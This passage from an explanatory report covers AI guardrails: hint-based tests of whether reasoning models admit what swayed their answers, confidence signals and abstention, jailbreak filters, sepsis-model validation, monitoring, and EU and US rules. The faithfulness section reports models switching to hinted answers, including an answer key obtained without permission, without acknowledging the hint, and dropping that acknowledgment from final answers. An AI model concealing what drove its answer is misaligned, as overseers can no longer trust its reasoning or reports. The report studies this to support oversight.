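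*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, released up to early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with six kinds of hint. Five of the six added text to the question, and these five changed 10,276 answers to the hinted one. Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

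| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

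The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion, probably because reasoning can mention a hint without admitting reliance on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor's view, includes a promise to solve the problem independently and then gives a bad argument for C would pass the phrase search but should fail the single judge. The choice of method also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first of the 12 models with the phrase search, at 98.9%, to seventh with the single judge, at 68.3%. With the single judge, the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably more faithful.

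Some of the changed answers may have nothing to do with the hint. Young's sixth kind of hint only moved the target answer to position A, which gives a model very little to follow when it sees one question at a time, but 186 answers still changed to the target. If 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row were accidental, and the reasoning in those cases rightly didn't mention the hint, excluding them would raise the single judge's rate for that row from 35.5% to about 50%.

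DeepSeek-R1's rate depends heavily on the test. It was 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. That comparison is more informative than any of the three R1 rates alone, because both models were given the same test.

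People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final letter wouldn't learn about the colleague's note.

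Another test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the text. They found that this dependence varied a lot between tasks. Neither test can certify a whole explanation. For example, the hint test covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

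Incomplete reasoning can still help people catch a model doing something wrong, and researchers call this usefulness monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing developers is difficult. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently.

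### Four signals of confidence

A reject option for a language model needs a confidence score, and there are four common ways to get one. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model generates one at a time.)

| Signal | How software obtains it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer | Access to those probabilities |
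| Agreement across samples | Asks the same question several times and compares the answers | Several answers and a way to compare meanings |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | Text only |
| Self-verification | Asks the model whether its answer is correct | A second query, plus token probabilities for a graded score |

Suppose software asks the tenant's question ten times and gets "14 days" four times, "two weeks" three times and "28 days" three times. Counted by wording, no answer has a majority. Counted by meaning, 70% of the answers agree. Semantic entropy turns this into a score,

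$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers with meaning $k$. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. Here it is 0.61, while the same formula applied to wordings would give 1.09 and overstate the uncertainty. But agreement isn't evidence of truth if the model learned an outdated deadline, because all ten answers could repeat the same mistake.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared several signals for separating the mathematics questions that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve from those it should pass to a stronger model. They scored each signal with macro F1, which weighs both groups equally and is 1 for perfect sorting. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, so the extra samples helped very little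 here. Training-free methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57.

They also trained the model by reinforcement learning to judge its own ability before answering. This scored 0.80, slightly better than simple agreement, without generating a full solution first. Reinforcement learning preserved all of the model's original performance in mathematics, whereas fine-tuning the same model directly on "solve" and "delegate" labels preserved only 13%. A team that adds self-assessment to a model should therefore retest the model's ordinary answers.

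### When self-verification helps

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested self-verification on five open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each model scored every option by the likelihood of its tokens, either averaged or summed. It then estimated the probability that the option with the highest average was correct. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC measures how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and coverage is the largest share of questions the model could answer with an error rate of at most 10%.

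| Signal | AUROC, ARC | Coverage, ARC | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Coverage, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token likelihood | 0.555 | 0.9% | 0.593 | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 46.3% | 0.667 | 0.3% |
| Total token likelihood | 0.753 | 33.4% | 0.742 | 11.8% |

On the science questions, self-verification improved results enough to justify a second query. On the misconception questions, it was useless at this error rate, although its AUROC was higher than the average likelihood's. The total likelihood did better on these questions and needs no second query. However, using it sometimes led to a different option being chosen, so part of its higher coverage may come from better answers instead of better confidence scores.

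Results for the other models varied widely. Self-verification helped Phi-2 and a smaller Qwen model on the science questions, but it made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B worse on both tasks. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363, so the model usually assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Rewording the verification question raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

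Phalod suggests that a second look may expose a slip in reasoning but not a false belief, since the model would apply the same belief when checking. That is plausible, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. A hospital or law firm would therefore do well to test self-verification on its own questions, including ones that people commonly get wrong.

### Do models act on their stated confidence?

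A model that states a low confidence should decline to answer when a mistake would be costly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, the model should answer only if its probability $c$ of being right satisfies

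$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10, and 99% for a penalty of 100. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of questions, but neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much. Explicitly telling the models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

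The table shows the average scores of four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, for penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues scaled the scores so that they can be compared across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score | Score if software enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
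| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it, and the gains in the last column support this. But even with the rule enforced, all ten models scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The stated percentages were far too high. For GPT-4.1-mini, they differed from its actual accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. So the information was poor on these questions, and a hospital that took the percentages literally would accept too many wrong answers even with the rule enforced.

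### Thresholds for open-ended answers

It is safer to use the confidence score only to rank answers and to choose the threshold from labelled cases, using the same finite-sample bounds as for ordinary classifiers. Dong and Shinnou did this for seven open models, using semantic entropy over ten samples. They repeatedly split the questions in half, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. The table shows results for a target error rate of 5% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-text answers.

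| Model | Error rate without abstaining | Coverage at the 5% target | Splits with no valid threshold (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 |

The coverage figures are averages over only the splits that produced a threshold, so the last figure comes from a single split. Llama answered more questions than the larger Qwen model despite making more errors overall, which suggests that semantic entropy was better at ranking Llama's answers.

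In nearly all cases, the average error among answered questions was below the target. However, these experiments used the version of the method that doesn't correct for trying many thresholds, and a good average doesn't show how often individual thresholds exceeded the target. On a set of commonsense questions, the method found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error in those was 5.5%. One would expect this if some of the thresholds passed by luck.

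Defining an error is a bigger problem for open text. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. By that measure, "You have 28 days to appeal" could easily pass as a match for "You have 14 days to appeal". The bound would then apply to dissimilar answers, but the tenant cares whether the deadline is right.

The choice of judge may greatly affect the measured error rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, also tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but used another language model to judge the answers. Even after they used semantic entropy to withhold the least certain 27% of answers, 22% of the rest were wrong, whereas Dong and Shinnou found only 12.5% wrong without withholding any. Different prompts and samples of questions could explain some of this gap.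 Still, a guarantee for a medical or legal system depends on accurate labels, so experts should check at least a sample of them.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know. Such models often make fewer errors than an ordinary model with a confidence threshold, which looks like evidence that they have learned when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues show that most of the advantage has another source. They compare the two approaches at the same coverage $c$ and split the error rate among answered questions into

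$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, as a share of the answered questions. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. A model trained to abstain also declines to answer 30 questions, including 24 that the original got wrong. On the other 70, it corrects six of the original's errors but gets two questions wrong that the original got right. It makes 12 errors, or 17%, even though it is no better than the threshold at choosing which answers to withhold.

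Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL, a leading method for training models to abstain, declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. Semantic entropy, a confidence score, reached 84.6% with no training. A basic token-likelihood score reached only 59.5%, so a study that used it as the comparison would have attributed to TruthRL a benefit that semantic entropy already provides. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

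Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and added a confidence threshold afterwards. They estimated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. At matched coverage, this gave a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. This advantage came from the one reasoning model they tested, and the approach did very slightly worse on the other two models. The clearer benefit is that a hospital can move the threshold without retraining, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. They could use semantic entropy instead, but it takes several queries per question.

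### Input and output filters

Many language-model services also use filters, which are usually separate classifiers. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers and can block requests such as those for instructions for making a weapon. An output filter checks the answer during or after generation and can catch harmful text even when the request looked harmless.

A filter's miss rate is the share of forbidden content it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted content it blocks. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are forbidden, and a filter has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It blocks 95 forbidden messages and 999 permitted ones, so more than nine in ten blocked messages are permitted. In a medical service, some of these permitted messages could be urgent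 questions about an overdose.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both kinds of error. The classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals of ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That miss rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attackers can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the assumption that future cases resemble the calibration set is weaker here than for loan applications. If the same disguise fools two filters, using both helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

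Even a filter with no errors of either kind wouldn't establish that an answer is correct, because it only checks whether the text belongs to a forbidden category. If the tenant has 14 days to appeal and the model tells her she has 28, the answer contains nothing forbidden, so the filter should let it through. The same is true of a wrong dose in a reply to a permitted medical question. A low miss rate is therefore no evidence that the answers the filter lets through are true.

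Software can check some of a language model's statements against a trusted record. For example, a bank that uses a language model to write refusal letters could block any letter whose reasons differ from those its credit model listed. This would catch a letter that gives income as the reason when the credit model listed delinquencies, but it wouldn't catch an error in the list. Most medical and legal questions have no such list.

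## What must be shown before deployment and watched afterwards?

A model can pass all its developer's tests and still fail in the hospital that buys it, because that hospital has different patients, records and staff. The buyer therefore needs its own evidence, and it makes sense to collect the cheapest and safest evidence first:

1. Run the model on the hospital's own past cases and measure its accuracy.
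2. Run it on current patients in a silent trial, in which the software records the outputs but shows them to nobody.
3. Test each guardrail, then test them together.
4. Let some staff use the whole system, and compare their results with those of staff who work as before.

### Accuracy on local data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical-records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It was a logistic regression, which people can usually interpret, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept its details secret.

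*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The table shows the results when a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

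The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 460 cases, so the model was only a little better than chance. Only 183 of the correct alerts, or one for every 38 alerts overall, were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled three independent studies and got 0.65. Much of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, and a researcher quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called that definition imprecise, although he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. The onset time assigned to sepsis also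 matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and a test that dates the onset too late counts that rise as an early warning.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses boosted decision trees and lets each customer fine-tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned it.

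| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the second version beat it at every one. But the right threshold varied so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37.

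The last column also matters because Epic advises against relying on a score from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In effect, the model has a reject option. If we count those patients as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of the tested cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

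### A silent trial

Archived records can make a model look better than it will be in use. A blood result may carry the time a nurse took the sample, even though the software received the result two hours later. A silent trial exposes such delays because the model can use only the data that has arrived.

It also shows how many alerts the staff would have to handle. At the four health systems, the second version produced 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

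The trial has to run long enough to include many sepsis cases. A hospital needs about 370 cases to estimate a 60% detection rate to within five percentage points. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, it has to observe about 7,400 patients.

Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff can see the alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert can prompt those orders and so make the prediction appear correct. It can also lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, and then look like a false alarm.

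The four health systems couldn't test both versions silently because they relied on these models for care. Instead, they compared the sepsis rate after the change with earlier rates and found no significant difference. This makes a large distortion less likely, though the alerts could still have changed which patients met the definition.

### Why the error rates of layers don't multiply

Each kind of guardrail needs its own test. A constraint needs a proof or a search for violations, a reject option needs an upper bound on selective risk, and an output filter needs a measured miss rate and false-alarm rate. The hospital should also feed in deliberate faults, such as an impossible blood reading, and check that the referral reaches a doctor.

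Testing guardrails separately doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose a confidence threshold and a human reviewer each catch 90% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, 10% of the errors pass the threshold and the reviewer misses a tenth of those, leaving 1%. But if the reviewer can't recognise half of the errors that pass the threshold, that half, 5% of all errors, remains. The reviewer also misses a tenth of the other half, so 5.5% remain in total.

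If the two checks miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that passes both is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

When each check misses 10%, the rate at which both miss is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$, the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. A correlation of 1 gives 10%, so the second check adds nothing in that case.

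Failures of different checks are likely to be somewhat correlated because the checks often share a source of error. If a loan file contains a wrong but plausible income, the model, the novelty filter and the loan officer will all use the same figure. Seeing the model's answer can also lead a reviewer to repeat its mistakes.

To measure the combined miss rate, the hospital can run both checks on the same set of known errors and count how many pass both. With 200 errors, about two should pass both if the checks are independent, and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. The hospital should count false alarms the same way. If each check wrongly stops 5% of correct answers, the two together stop between 5% and 10% of them.

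### A trial of the whole process

Even a model with many false alarms can improve care if the process around it is good. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported a randomised trial of sepsis alerts from Epic's original model in MetroHealth's emergency department. When the alerts went to doctors and pharmacists, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Nobody could have predicted this result from the model's AUROC. The trial included only about 600 patients in one department, so other hospitals may not get the same benefit.

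Conversely, a more accurate model won't help if staff ignore its alerts. In the 2026 validation, the second version was more accurate, but the study wasn't designed to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

It's often better to assign whole wards than individual patients to such a trial, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start treating the others differently. The results have to include the referred cases.

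### When thresholds set on past data fail

A distribution shift can make a threshold unreliable even if the model is unchanged and each patient resembles earlier ones. Suppose 90% of the cases a hospital's model accepts come from its main site, where the error rate is 1%, and 10% come from a small clinic, where it is 11%. The overall error rate is 2%. If the clinic's share grows to 40%, the overall rate rises to 5%, although neither site's rate has changed.

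A disease can also become more common. The hospital in the earlier example cleared patients whose estimated probability of disease was below 5%. Suppose the estimates were calibrated when 10% of patients had the disease, and an outbreak raises this to 20%. If the disease still looks the same in each patient, everyone's odds of having it are now 2.25 times higher than the model estimates:

$$\frac{0.2/0.8}{0.1/0.9} = 2.25$$

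A patient with an estimated probability of 5% has a true probability of about 10.6%. To keep clearing only patients whose true probability is below 5%, the hospital would have to lower its threshold for the estimate to about 2.3%.

The relationship between the features and the outcome can change too. In a recession, borrowers with the same income and credit history may default more often than before. If the bank's applications look the same as last year's, software that only compares new inputs with old ones won't detect the change.

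### What to monitor

No single signal catches all of these changes.

| Signal | What a change could mean | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases the model declines | The patients or the data have changed | Confident errors |
| Share of outputs that staff override | The model has become worse, or staff trust it less | Errors that staff have stopped checking for |
| Errors in a random audit of accepted cases | Selective risk has changed | Rare errors, or errors that auditors also make |
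| Most common reasons in explanations | The applicants, the data or the model have changed | A shortcut the model has always used |

Override rates are especially ambiguous. If staff used to override 8% of outputs and now override 2%, the model may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking its outputs. Auditing cases they accepted can help tell these apart.

An audit has to be fairly large to detect a change quickly. Suppose the error rate among accepted cases rises from 2% to 5%. A hospital that audits 100 random cases a month and investigates when it finds six or more errors has a 38% chance of noticing in any month. If it audits 400 cases and investigates at 15 or more errors, the chance is about 90%. Either rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months if the error rate stayed at 2%.

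Explanations can give an early warning because a bank can produce them before it knows the outcomes of its decisions. If income was the principal reason for 20% of the bank's refusals last month and is the reason for 45% this month, someone should investigate. For example, a data supplier may have started sending monthly incomes instead of annual ones. The bank has to keep the explanation method and the baseline fixed, because changing either could also shift the reasons.

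### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis. A bank that defines default over two years won't know until October 2028 how its loans from October 2026 performed. It can watch for missed payments in the first three months, but it has to use data from older loans to check that early missed payments predict default well enough.

The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model overestimates the risk of people with short credit histories and the bank refuses them, it won't see evidence of the mistake. Retraining on approved borrowers won't correct this and could make it worse.

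One remedy is to approve a few applicants at random from those the bank would otherwise refuse. If there are 2,000 such applicants a year and the bank approves one in 20, it gets 100 outcomes. If 20 of the 100 default, the estimated default rate for the whole group is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 29%. The bank loses money on the extra defaults, and the borrowers who default also suffer. The bank could limit the harm by including only applicants close to the cut-off, but it would then have no outcomes for the rest.

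### Thresholds that change over time

If only the mix of cases has changed, the hospital can give its old calibration cases new weights. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to do this for conformal prediction. Each case's weight is the ratio of how common such a case is now to how common it was before. When the clinic's share of accepted cases grows from 10% to 40%, each of its calibration cases gets a weight of 4, and each case from the main site gets about 0.67. The estimated error rate becomes

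$$0.9 \times 0.67 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 4 \times 11\% \approx 5\%$$

This is the correct figure, and the hospital can calculate it before any new outcomes arrive. But the method assumes that the error rate within each site has stayed the same and the calibration set included enough clinic patients.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that doesn't need this assumption. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the threshold after every case. If $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 when the prediction set for case $t$ misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, then the setting for the next case is

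$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. With a permitted rate of 10% and a step of 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.009 and makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001 and makes them smaller. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes.

After $T$ cases, the average failure rate is within $(\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target, however the data change. With these settings, the limit is 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 cases but 9.1 points after 1,000, so the average failure rate over the first 1,000 cases could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Increasing the step $\gamma$ to 0.1 reduces the 1,000-case limit to one point, but makes the threshold swing much more from case to case.

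The guarantee is also only an average over time. Software could meet it with useless output, by returning every possible answer for nine cases out of ten and none for the tenth. The method also needs the true answer for every case, including those the model refers. This may be possible for sepsis, but a lender would know outcomes only for the people it approved, and would be adjusting this year's threshold with outcomes from two years ago.

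### What EU law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with AI in many medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays with standards and national authorities.

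Articles 13 to 15 are among the postponed provisions, so they bind nobody yet:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The instructions have to state its accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* shows. The overseers have to be able to override the output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.
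- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life. According to European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in its provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The sepsis case shows a practical shortcoming, because Epic could have declared an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in good faith and Michigan would still have measured 0.63. A declared figure helps a hospital only if the hospital also tests the model on its own patients.

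The Act separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", but it does not have to describe how the model computed its output.

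It's unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponement doesn't name it, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a bank could argue that the article has no effect before December 2027.

Many existing systems may also be exempt for longer. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model indefinitely without complying, which gives it a reason not to improve the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

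Data protection law already gives applicants a stronger right. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

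The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. The court suggests a counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can check with one query. The ruling doesn't require the company to show how often its assessments are wrong.

### What US guidance expects

US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks validate a model (generally before first using it), compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it afterwards. It also recommends validating models bought from vendors. The guidance mentions interpretability measures only as one way to assess a model's design. It calls for "effective challenge", in which independent experts scrutinize the model rather than review each decision.

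The guidance also recommends assessing risk across all of a bank's models together, because they may depend on each other or share data and assumptions. Correlated guardrails pose the same problem. But the guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so an override rule that undoes a model's monotonicity could fall outside it. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes or assesses loan files.

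A bank that ignores the guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or legal violations. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The separate duty to give reasons for refusing credit remains binding.

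The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients, tell users clearly about the device's limits, and plan how to monitor it. Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, lets manufacturers get advance approval for specified updates. They must submit a plan that describes each change, how they will test it and what could go wrong. An update to a threshold could qualify if the plan covers it.

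US law also gives some developers a reason to explain their software. Certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation won't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The experiment with biased models gives reason to doubt this.

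None of these EU or US rules sets a numerical standard for accuracy, faithfulness or the performance of human overseers.

| Rule | Explanation | Error rate | Human oversight | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | For the organisation using the system | Stated in the instructions | Described in the instructions | Logs and maintenance described in the instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs | Not required | Required | By overseers during use |
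| AI Act, Article 15 | Not required | Declared by the provider | Not required | Performance must stay consistent |
| AI Act, Article 86 | For the affected person | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | For the affected person | Not required | Not addressed | Not required |
| US banking guidance | Optional, as part of validation | Comparison with outcomes recommended | Expert review of the model recommended | Recommended |
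| FDA guidance on AI devices | Information for users recommended | Performance estimates recommended | Evidence that people can use the device safely | Plan recommended |

A hospital or bank therefore has to set its own limits, such as a minimum detection rate, a maximum number of alerts per day, and an audited error rate at which it will switch the model off. It should write them down before the silent trial, because once it has paid for the system it will be tempted to accept whatever performance it gets.
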